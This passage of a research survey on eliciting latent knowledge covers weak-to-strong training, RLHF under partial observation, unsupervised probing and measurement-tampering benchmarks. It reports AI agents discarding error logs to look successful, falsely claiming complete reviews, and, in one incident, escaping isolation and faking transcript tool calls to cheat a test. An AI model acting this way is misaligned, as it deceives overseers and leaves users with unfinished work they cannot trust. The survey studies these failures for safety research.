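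In November 2022, ARC turned to a different approach in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. On the training cases, the predictor forecasts footage of a diamond because light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. Researchers would look for this explanation in the predictor's computation, then check whether the predictor forecasts a diamond for the same reason when given a new plan. If a thief swaps the diamond for a replica between two frames, the footage stays the same but the usual explanation no longer applies. Because the method would not need a reporter that answers in words, researchers would not have to rule out a simulator. However, ARC did not have the precise notion of explanation that the method would require.

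The same post suggests small test cases, such as a grid where a robot pushes rocks and a diamond past two cameras. ARC saw very little reason to expect a simulator to be easier to learn in such cases, and thought that simply training a classifier should work. The worry applies to predictors far more complicated than the people questioning them.

The Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* says that by 2024 ARC was no longer pursuing most of the approaches in the 2021 report. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a further change in 2025, towards learning more about a network's outputs than random samples would reveal, because a dangerous behaviour may be too rare to appear in any sample. For simple networks with random weights, ARC can now estimate the average output from the weights more efficiently than by running the network many times. One of its researchers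 says in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that the search for abnormal reasons is "mostly on the back burner" and that he cannot say how it would work. ARC's change of direction gives little support to the hope that one of the simple penalties would be enough, though it doesn't show that the original problem is insoluble.

### Weak teachers and strong students

Whether strong models actually copy their evaluators is partly an empirical question, and Burns and colleagues at OpenAI found a way to study it in 2023. They let a small model play the evaluator. They first trained it on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. Then they trained a much larger model on those labels, and trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers to see what it could do at best. Their measure was

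performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (best case − teacher),

where each term is an accuracy. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0%, and one that does as well as if it had seen the correct answers scores 100%. For example, an old image classifier called AlexNet labelled pictures with 56.6% accuracy. A stronger vision model reached 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after training on correct ones, so it recovered 7.6 of 18.3 points, or about 42% of the gap.

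The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest teachers, but over 40% when teacher and student were close in size. When predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. Developers use such predictions to train chatbots, so this is the least encouraging result for feedback on AI systems.

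The students did copy some of their teachers' mistakes. They agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, and when a student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell. Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by adding a training term that rewards a student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the teacher's labels. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the typical recovery on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. The term did not help in every setting, and it would presumably give the same reward to a student that was confident in its simulation of the teacher.

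Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them. This seems like good news about inductive bias, but Burns and colleagues say that imitation may be easier to avoid in their experiments than with human evaluators. The students had practised predicting people, but never the small language models that supervised them. They had also probably seen many of the questions discussed online, often with the right answers.

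The teachers in these experiments made mistakes during training, but Burns and colleagues also tried training models on only easy examples with correct labels. Models trained on easy chess puzzles did better on puzzles overall, but on the hardest ones they did no better than without the training, or slightly worse. Large models often did well on language questions after training on easy ones. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports stress tests of more recent methods for questions beyond human supervision, in which no technique performed reliably.

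### Random and systematic errors

How much a student improves on its teacher depends heavily on what kind of mistakes the teacher makes. Burns and colleagues showed this with science questions. The student was a simple classifier that read a language model's internal activations, and the teacher was a similar classifier that saw only some of those activations. The student could therefore reproduce the teacher's mistakes exactly, and it was hardly more accurate than the teacher. When they replaced the teacher's mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they instead added random mistakes to the teacher's own, the student corrected the random ones and finished close to the teacher's original accuracy.

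An exact formula for a simple case shows why. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) considers a student that fits a straight-line relationship between *d* input features and the labels, using *n* examples. The teacher's labels contain random noise with variance *τ*² and a systematic error with an average square of *S*. The student's expected squared error is then

*S* + *τ*²*d* / (*n* − *d* − 1).

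With 10 features, a noise variance of 1 and a systematic error of 0.05, the student's error is 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15 after 111 examples and 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06 after 1,011. More examples reduce the second term towards zero, but the error never falls below 0.05. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) makes the same point about students that learn by matching a biased teacher. These students start training without any knowledge that would favour the truth over a systematic mistake, but a pretrained model may have such knowledge.

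A student can also escape a systematic error by being unable to learn it. If a valuer overestimates the price of every house with a red door, a student that never sees the doors cannot learn that error. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a general version of this for students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels. In one of their examples, the teachers all have an average squared error of 5. The student's error is 6 when the larger part of the teacher's error lies in a direction the student can represent, and 3 when it does not. The student can do worse than its teacher because its own limitations add further error.

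This kind of filtering gives little reassurance in ELK, where the worry is about an AI that can represent the evaluator's mistakes. Li and Cai also show that developers cannot always tell whether the filtering is happening. They construct two situations in which the teachers, the students and all the unlabelled data are identical, but the correct labels differ. Training on the first teacher's labels improves on that teacher in one situation and makes things worse in the other. Developers need some correct labels to tell which situation they are in.

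Other theoretical work disagrees about how far students can recover from a teacher's systematic faults. In the linear models of *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), students filter out noise, but the teacher's blind spots limit what they can learn. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, find that students can improve a great deal even when bias dominates the teacher's error. In some cases, a student learns at the best possible rate from a teacher whose own error does not shrink with more data. This bias comes from how the teacher fits its data. An evaluator fooled by a hacked camera makes a different kind of systematic error, and the result gives no reason to think a student would correct it.

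### When students pick up mistakes

A model trained on a weaker model's labels can correct their errors at first, then copy them if training continues. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analysed a small image-recognition network learning from a simpler one. With plenty of data, the student corrected its teacher's labels early in training, but further training could make it worse. This matches the rise and fall in accuracy that Burns and colleagues saw in large language models. Stopping early would help, but choosing the best moment requires correct answers to test against.

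Students also have trouble when their training cases differ from their teacher's. Most photographs of cows show them on grass, so a weak teacher may partly rely on the grass to recognise cows. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied what happens when the share of unusual cases, such as cows in a desert, differs between the teacher's training data and the student's. In their theory, a student with enough labels always outperforms its teacher if the shares are equal, but may not if they differ, however many labels it gets. Retraining the student on the cases where it was most confident improved results consistently across ten pairs of models. For a vault AI, the unusual cases are hidden thefts, which may be much more common under a powerful planner than in the evaluator's experience.

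The student's behaviour before training may matter most. *ErrOPD* (2026) examines a method in which a student model writes its own outputs and learns from how a teacher model rates them. The teacher tended to make a particular mistake. Students from the Qwen3 family that already made this mistake in at least 0.11% of their outputs were making it at least half as often as the teacher within 42 training steps. A student that never made it did not pick it up, because its outputs never contained the mistake for the teacher to rate highly. The threshold was sharp, between 0.05% and 0.11%, and was different for another model.

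A student that started without its teacher's fault sometimes still learned it. In a further experiment, the teacher tended to end a list one item too early, while the student often ran past the end and never stopped early. Training stopped the student from running past the end but also taught it to stop early, because the same internal numbers control both behaviours. When the teacher did not have this fault, training corrected the student's overrunning without teaching it to stop early.

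These were small formatting mistakes, and nobody seems to have measured the same threshold for simulating an evaluator. But a model trained on human text has often had to write what a mistaken person would say, so it would probably give the evaluator's answer in place of its own at least occasionally. These results suggest that training could reinforce this behaviour even if it appeared in only one output in a thousand.

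## When the AI's actions shape what the evaluator sees

The theorem about learnable mistakes assumes that the AI's answer does not affect the evaluator's verdict. But an AI that runs software, argues for a conclusion or reports on its own work helps produce the evidence people use to judge it. The SmartVault's AI, for example, could tamper with the camera. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what can go wrong when such an AI is trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots.

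In the version they study, a person looks at two runs of the AI and picks the better one. From many such choices, a program infers how much the person values each run, and training then steers the AI towards valuable runs. The value of a run *s* is its return *G*(*s*), the sum of the rewards for everything that happens in it. A person who sees everything prefers *s* to another run *s′* with probability

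σ(*β*(*G*(*s*) − *G*(*s′*))), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ).

Equal returns give a probability of one half, and *β* sets how strongly a difference in return affects the choice. Each probability corresponds to exactly one difference, so enough choices reveal every return up to a constant shared by all runs. This constant doesn't affect which policy is best.

Now suppose the person sees only part of what happened, such as a log file. Write *O*(*s*) for what run *s* shows them, and *B*(*s′* | *o*) for how probable they consider run *s′* after seeing *o*. They can only compare the returns they believe in:

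*G*ₒᵦₛ(*s*) = the sum over all runs *s′* of *B*(*s′* | *O*(*s*)) × *G*(*s′*).

Ordinary RLHF assumes that the person saw everything, so it treats this believed return as the real one. Lang and colleagues show that, if comparisons are unlimited and events fully determine the observations, RLHF favours the policy with the highest average believed return.

### A failed installation

In one example, an AI assistant installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, software for running calculations on graphics cards. The evaluator reads the log. The assistant can run the CUDA installation normally or add an instruction that discards error messages. A successful installation appears in the log either way. If the installation fails and the assistant has discarded the errors, the log shows only the driver installation, exactly as it would if the assistant had never tried to install CUDA.

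The driver is worth 1 point to the evaluator, and a working CUDA is worth another 10. A failed installation subtracts 5 points, and hiding the failure subtracts 1 more. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and an evaluator who sees no mention of CUDA in the log thinks the assistant is equally likely to have stopped early or hidden a failure. The evaluator's expected return for that log is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, compared with −4 for a log that shows the failure.

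| Policy | Real return if CUDA fails | Believed return if CUDA fails | Average real return | Average believed return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install CUDA, log errors | −4 | −4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA, discard errors | −5 | −2 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stop after the driver | n/a | n/a | 1.0 | −2.0 |

An assistant that logs its errors would serve the evaluator best, but RLHF selects the one that discards them. This happens even though the evaluator already thinks a hidden failure is as likely as not. They would have to be more than 5/6 sure of one before logging errors looked better to them. When Lang and colleagues trained agents in a simulation of this example, the agents' behaviour switched at exactly the calculated threshold.

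A more suspicious evaluator can cause a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, and the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. The assistant should stop after installing the driver, for a return of 1. But stopping leaves a silent log, which the evaluator values at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4. Attempting the CUDA installation with full logging has an average return of −2.5, which the evaluator estimates correctly, so RLHF selects it. The assistant then attempts an installation that will probably fail, because the evaluator would probably mistake a silent log for a hidden failure.

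### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two errors that an evaluator can make about a run:

- overestimation error = *G*ₒᵦₛ(*s*) − *G*(*s*) if this is positive, and 0 otherwise;
- underestimation error = *G*(*s*) − *G*ₒᵦₛ(*s*) if this is positive, and 0 otherwise.

With even odds, the evaluator overestimates a hidden failure by 3 points. Half of all attempts fail, so the policy that discards errors has an average overestimation error of 1.5 points. When an assistant stops after the driver, the suspicious evaluator underestimates it by 5.4 points.

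A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to a reference policy, if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher average believed return. It shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error but a lower average real return. In the second case the evaluator is better informed, but the loss in real return outweighs that benefit. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends the whole of a weekly one-hour meeting with an advisor going over last week's work, when doing so for 15 minutes would have left time to discuss what to do next.

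Their main theorem concerns a policy that is best by believed return but not by real return, and compares it with one that is best by real return but not by believed return. If observations are deterministic, the first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second. This follows from a simple identity:

average believed return = average real return + average overestimation error − average underestimation error.

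The policy that RLHF selects has the higher believed return but the lower real return. This can only happen if the evaluator overestimates that policy's return more, underestimates it less, or both. More overestimation together with a higher believed return is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with a lower real return is called overjustification.

The theorem doesn't show that partial observation always makes RLHF go wrong, or how much real return is lost when it does. It also depends on the evaluator not knowing which policy produced the run. Lang and colleagues show that if an ideal reasoner knew the policy exactly, a case they call unrealistic, errors about individual runs would cancel and the average believed return would equal the real one. Still, an evaluator who noticed that the assistant never stops after the driver would start to read a silent log as a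 failure, so evaluators who learn during training might avoid some of the problem.

"Deceptive" here implies nothing about what the AI believes. The assistant chooses to discard error messages before it can know whether there will be any, and it makes no false statement. The resulting record looks better than the facts, but this does not meet Friedl and colleagues' definition of dishonesty.

### When the designers know what the evaluator believes

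Ordinary RLHF goes wrong partly because it relies on an incorrect model of the evaluator, so Lang and colleagues also ask what designers could infer if they knew *B* exactly. In some cases, but not all, the designers could recover the real return function up to the usual constant.

Knowing the evaluator's beliefs can help designers recover the true values, as in an example where an assistant installs Python and may then install NumPy, a library for it. A successful NumPy installation leaves no trace in the log unless the assistant asks for a long, detailed one, which the evaluator dislikes. Stopping after Python is worth 1 and a quiet success is worth 6. If the evaluator sees a silent log and thinks there is only a 10% chance of a quiet success, the believed return is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5. With even odds of success, ordinary RLHF would choose the detailed log, which has an average true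 return of 2.5, although installing quietly averages 3. Returns are sums of rewards, and other logs reveal enough of the rewards to show that stopping is worth 1. Designers who know about the 10% can then solve for the value of a quiet success and get 6.

This approach cannot repair the CUDA example. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant discarded errors, so the evaluator's choices depend only on the average value of the two cases. If the evaluator considers them equally likely, values of 10 and 10 lead to the same choices as −80 for a success with logging and 100 for a success without it. A program that settled on the second pair would train the assistant to discard errors, and further comparisons would never correct it.

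In general, two return functions are indistinguishable if, apart from a constant, they have the same average under the evaluator's beliefs for everything the evaluator might see. Lang and colleagues write the set of undetectable differences as

ker *B* ∩ im Γ.

The set im Γ contains every return function that some assignment of rewards to states can produce, and ker *B* contains the return functions that average to zero whatever the evaluator sees. If the zero function is the only one in both sets, the evaluator's choices determine the return function.

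Lang and colleagues tried giving the program the evaluator's true beliefs in four simulated settings where ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. This led to the best policy in three of them. According to the theory, an ambiguity remained in one of the three, and they attributed that success to luck. In the fourth setting, the assistant kept discarding errors.

In practice, designers would have to estimate *B*, that is, how probable a person considers each possible course of events, given anything that person might see. These probabilities differ between people, and a rational person's depend on how they expect the AI to behave, so designers would have to model those expectations too. In a complicated environment, people don't have beliefs about complete courses of events. Lang and colleagues suggest instead modelling people's beliefs about the few features that matter to them. They also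 prove that, where there is no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in *B* causes only a small error in the inferred returns. That helps only if people choose roughly according to the formula with σ, which Lang and colleagues accept is false in practice.

Another option is to let the evaluator ask the AI what happened, but that requires solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The model also leaves out anything the AI tells the evaluator about its results, even though persuasive words are often the easiest evidence for a language model to produce.

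### Judging an argument in three minutes

Training can make a language model more convincing without making it more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small models, each with about 7 billion adjustable numbers and much less capable than today's. One answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve hard puzzles.

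For the questions, Wen and colleagues used two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of such arguments, and the other was trained on the general preferences of chatbot users. For the programs, they first watched how people checked code. People mostly wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. To count as correct, a program had to pass all the available tests, 34 on average.

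The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students who knew Python, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. They earned more for correct judgements. Nothing was hidden from them, but they had too little time to check everything, so correctness was latent for them in much the same way as the LiDAR scene was for the drone's operator. RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed the evaluators' judgements considerably:

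| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' accuracy | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 57.1% → 41.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 59.2% → 51.8% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 68.7% → 54.3% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the models were trained with the first reward, evaluators judged their work less accurately than they would have by tossing a coin. Those checking programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not being lazy. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. Afterwards it argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence, such as economic statistics. The programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read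 code, so people relied on their own tests, which its faulty programs often passed.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often, so the flawed reward probably caused the effect. Lang and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence for deceptive inflation.

It is much less clear that the models knew which of their outputs were wrong. A program that passes two easy tests earns the reward whether or not the model has noticed its fault, and a small model may answer wrongly because it misunderstood a long passage. Wen and colleagues tried a type of probe that had worked almost perfectly on a model trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own models. Those models may have had no internal record of the errors, or the probe may have targeted the wrong thing.

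### Agents that overstate their work

AI agents now do programming tasks that take hours, and the person who set the task often reads little more than the final report. What the report says is an observed variable, while what the agent did is latent unless somebody reads the transcript, the record of its commands and their results. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt wrote in April 2026 that, in his experience, AIs oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished. He saw this mostly on large tasks and tasks that a program cannot easily check.

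Evidence from everyday use supports him. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports from real conversations between developers and agents and found a false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. They also examined 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected. About 69% of these claims overstated the success of the task. Users needed another 4.3 messages on average to deal with such a problem.

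Many of these claims may have been honest mistakes. In one case, an agent said that its change would ensure that certain database tables existed, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent rechecked its routine only after that, and found that it skipped every instruction because each one began with a comment. The agent had apparently believed its report. Yang and colleagues compared each report with the transcript up to that point, so agents could have caught their false claims by checking, but the comparison doesn't show that they had noticed the errors.

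A claim about whether the agent opened a file leaves less room for honest error. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five reviewing jobs, such as deciding whether a payment service was ready for release. Each job involved 100 or more files, which fitted comfortably within what the models could read. The researchers instructed the agents to describe how they had scoped their review, then checked the transcripts and counted a file as covered if even one distinctive line of it had appeared there.

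In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed that the review was complete. In 27.5% it didn't mention the gap, and in 19.6% it admitted it. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but they had at least warned the user. The researchers designed the jobs to make thorough reading tedious, so these rates are not estimates for agents' work in general.

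Here the evidence against the claim was in the agent's context, the text available to it when it wrote the report. This is stronger evidence than showing that the claim was false, but a model can fail to use information in its context, and Smyth and colleagues make no claim about intent. Agents reviewing a faulty mathematical proof sometimes restated the bad step in its correct form, then certified that they had checked the argument line by line. Smyth and colleagues suspect that these agents recognised a familiar proof and didn't check the one in front of them. Some agents also delegated reading to other agents and may have trusted what they were told. In a separate experiment, requiring delegation cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews that misled the reader rose from 81% to 94%.

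Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations, which correspond closely to the two theorems of Friedl and colleagues. Graders may have rewarded convincing reports of unfinished work, so that false claims earned more than honest ones. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did the work they reported, so the reward never distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation. The first fits the finding of Højmark and colleagues that later checkpoints of o3 sided more with the grader. It also fits OpenAI's account, which Smyth and colleagues cite, that o3 made false claims about its actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. Three later OpenAI models in the reviewing test still misled the reader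 in 94% of their incomplete reviews, so the training did not carry over well to tasks that were long rather than impossible.

Yang and colleagues mention a more direct example of training having this effect. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that learns to predict the output of software tools, began adding assurances of success to its predictions. Its scores from an AI judge rose, but its accuracy did not. The model need not have known the assurances were false, because adding them raised its scores whether it knew or not. Some judges are less easily persuaded. In another test that Yang and colleagues cite, fixed persuasive replies with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons.

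Developers can look inside their models for signs of what they know. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes a case in which the model said it had tested its work from end to end when it had not. In another, it concluded that it had found a security problem from a test it never ran. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activations indicated that it was aware of breaking rules when it took reckless or destructive actions for a user. Similar awareness during a false report would be good evidence of dishonesty, but this finding is about the actions and may not apply to the reports.

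There are signs of improvement. According to Digital Applied (2026), the June card gives a rate of 4.6% for dishonest summaries of code, down from 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the public version of the same model, Claude Fable 5, falsely claimed a complete review in 74% of its incomplete runs in the test by Smyth and colleagues, so honesty about code changes may not extend to honesty about unread files. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports fewer false claims of completion than for earlier models. It also reports that the newer model was more willing to assert things it knew to be false when a developer's instructions asked it to and it judged the harm to be low.

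The clearest case of agents shaping the evidence is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Smyth and colleagues summarise an investigation of it by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Agents that were supposed to run in isolation hacked Hugging Face's infrastructure while trying to cheat on a test of hacking skill. They expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts, so they tried out ways of altering them, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. An agent that sets out to fake the record of a command presumably represents that the real record would look different. Reading transcripts would have exposed the unread files in the reviewing test, but it protects an evaluator only if the agent cannot tamper with them.

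## Telling honest answers from plausible ones when the truth is unavailable

Developers can't find out whether a trained reporter is honest or simulates its evaluator just by asking it new questions and having the evaluator mark the answers. A simulator would score at least as well as an honest reporter.

Looking inside the model does not avoid this problem by itself. Researchers often do this with a probe, a small classifier that extracts information from the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes on the way to its output. A probe that extracts the evaluator's opinion will match the evaluator's labels at least as well as one that extracts the truth.

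To test whether a method can tell honest answers from plausible ones, researchers build cases where they know the truth. They give the method only what real developers would have, such as unlabelled questions or labels for easy ones, and use the truth to score the results. A test like this can show that a method fails. It gives weaker evidence that a method works, because people can understand the test cases, while developers want the method for cases that people can't understand.

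### Consistency in place of labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without an evaluator in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true.

CCS takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". A language model reads both texts, and the researchers record its activations at the end of each. They subtract the average activation for all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't just detect which word came last. The probe then gives each text a probability of being true. Write *p*⁺ for the probability it gives the "Yes" text and *p*⁻ for the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average over all questions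 of

(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises hedging. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and 1 and 0 give zero. The formula contains no labels, so an evaluator's mistakes cannot affect it. It also doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading was more accurate, though they describe a way to determine this in principle, using statements joined by "and".

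"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) on six language models and ten sets of questions. CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, leaving out one model that had already trained on most of the data. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after a correction for their tendency to favour one answer, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%.

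The result most relevant to ELK came from prompts that began with wrongly answered questions. These cut the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS applied to the same model stayed accurate, at 83.8%. The model's internal activations seemed to contain correct answers that its output did not give. However, Burns and colleagues mention in a footnote that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the prompts may have lowered accuracy merely by being unfamiliar. They also did not test an actively deceptive model.

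### Bananas, sheds and Alice

CCS depends on few other things inside a language model being as consistent as truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this consistency doesn't single out truth. Take any yes-or-no property of the questions, and let *h* be 1 for questions that have it and 0 for the rest. A probe with *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h* has a loss of

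(*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*)))² + min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0.

After a perfect camera hack in the SmartVault, a probe that tracks the truth assigns a probability of 0 to "Yes, the diamond is still there" and 1 to "No". A probe that tracks the evaluator's verdict assigns 1 and 0. Both have zero loss under Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), so CCS gives no reason to prefer one over the other, and neither do perfect labels. The proof doesn't show that training will find the wrong probe, or that a simple probe could represent every such property. As Farquhar and colleagues say, that depends on inductive bias.

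In one experiment, the researchers gave film reviews to the language model Chinchilla and used CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, to detect whether each review was positive. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of the probes instead identified the added word 100% of the time.

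Adding an opinion to the prompt disrupted the probes as much as adding a random word. The researchers told the model that Alice was an expert on reviews and that everyone copied her answers, then added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion and classified the reviews poorly. In a subtler version, Alice sorted texts by topic but always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. The prompt didn't include her answer to the final question, yet almost half of the CCS probes answered questions about companies as she would have. Other unsupervised methods mostly got those questions right.

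Farquhar and colleagues caution that when the prompt states Alice's opinion, the probe may only be detecting whether two words in the prompt match. These experiments therefore may not show that a probe can read a simulated person's beliefs, although they are often interpreted that way. Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS made much the same predictions as a method that ignores consistency and looks for the direction in which the paired activations vary most. This suggests that the consistency formula contributed little and that both methods were finding whichever feature was most prominent in the activations.

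*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed repairing CCS by grouping similar pairs of activations and normalising each group separately to remove distracting features. The method did not appreciably help when Canavan and colleagues later tried it on maths problems that came with a professor's opinion.

### Tests from 2023

Two groups built test cases in 2023 that allowed a fairer comparison of methods. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it names Bob. For example, Bob accepts a sum only if the answer's first digit is one too high, so he accepts 31 + 25 = 66 and rejects 31 + 25 = 56. The researchers trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones.

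The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On hard questions, probes trained to reproduce Bob's answers averaged 0.53, and probes trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts averaged 0.87. The method that transferred best from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones reached 0.79, which recovers 75% of the gap. CCS recovered 54%. Because CCS doesn't need labels, the researchers could also train it on every question, including those nobody could label in practice, but it then recovered only 15%.

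The models therefore kept a good deal of information about the right answer while giving the wrong one. This information was easiest to recover with probes in the middle layers of the network. In later layers, the probes' predictions sometimes tracked what the model was about to output.

This is encouraging, but the test can't rule out the possibility that matters most for ELK, which is that a probe has learned to predict what the labeler would say instead of what is true. The probes learned from Alice's answers, and Alice is always right, so both kinds of probe would do equally well. Mallen and colleagues separated the truth from the model's output, but not from the labeler's opinion.

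*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents a closer match to the vault example. In one of its four datasets, a short Python program puts a diamond in a list, and then a "robber" and a "protector" each run code. Three measurements check the shine and hardness of the contents and whether their description includes the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber takes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard, and the protector has rewritten the code that reports the shine and the description, so all three measurements indicate a diamond.

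A method is given a trusted set of programs, whose measurements are always right, and an untrusted set, whose measurements may be wrong. It also has a model that has learned to predict the measurements, including tampered ones. The method must distinguish programs that kept the diamond from those that only appear to have done so. A classifier that had learned to predict the measurements would fail at this, as an evaluation simulator would.

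One of the techniques uses failed tampering. If two measurements indicate a diamond and the third does not, something has probably interfered, even if nobody knows what. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to recognise such cases, hoping that it would also detect tampering that made all three measurements falsely indicate a diamond. This technique and three others clearly beat simple baselines on the diamond programs. It also did best on a set of stories about an AI with a profit target, in some of which the AI deceives its auditors. But it depends on tampering sometimes failing, and Roger and colleagues note that two of their datasets contain no strong evidence of failed attempts.

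On the most realistic dataset, where the task is to tell whether a program is correct or merely passes its tests, no technique did much better than the baselines. The models may have had little knowledge to elicit, since they predicted the test results poorly and did poorly even when the researchers trained them on the truth, so this result doesn't necessarily count against the techniques. In all four datasets, researchers arranged the tampering in advance, and no AI had learned to tamper to earn a reward.

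### Looking for unusual reasons

Mallen and colleagues also tried a simple form of mechanistic anomaly detection, ARC's idea of checking whether a model has reached its answer in an unusual way. They recorded the output of a probe at every layer of the model for each of Alice's easy questions, fitted a bell-shaped distribution to these outputs, and flagged any new question whose outputs lay far from the centre.

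The best version of the detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. It seems to have responded mostly to a change in how the model answered, rather than to Bob's name. A detector that relied only on the name should have worked equally well on every kind of question. This one was nearly perfect on most kinds but noticeably worse on three, including questions about capital cities, where Bob's training had changed the model's answers much less.

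A detector of this kind might also flag honest plans that were unfamiliar, and developers would have to set the threshold for what is too unusual without labelled examples. Mallen and colleagues point out that this could be difficult when the trusted examples are all easy but the detector has to treat honest answers to hard questions as normal.

### Labels that predict one another

Internal coherence maximisation (ICM) is a more recent attempt to do without an evaluator, and it has produced much better results than CCS. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, begin with a pretrained model, one that has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant. (Jiaxin Wen also led the 2024 experiment in which people had three minutes to judge an argument.) The method searches for a set of labels that make sense together, and then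 trains the model on them. It gives a set of labels the score

*α* × (the sum over all examples of log *P*(label | example, all the other labels)) − (number of contradictions),

where *P* is the pretrained model's own probability and *α* sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is high when the model can easily guess each label after seeing the rest. Giving every example the same label would also make the labels easy to guess, so the second part subtracts points for contradictions, such as marking two different answers to a sum as correct.

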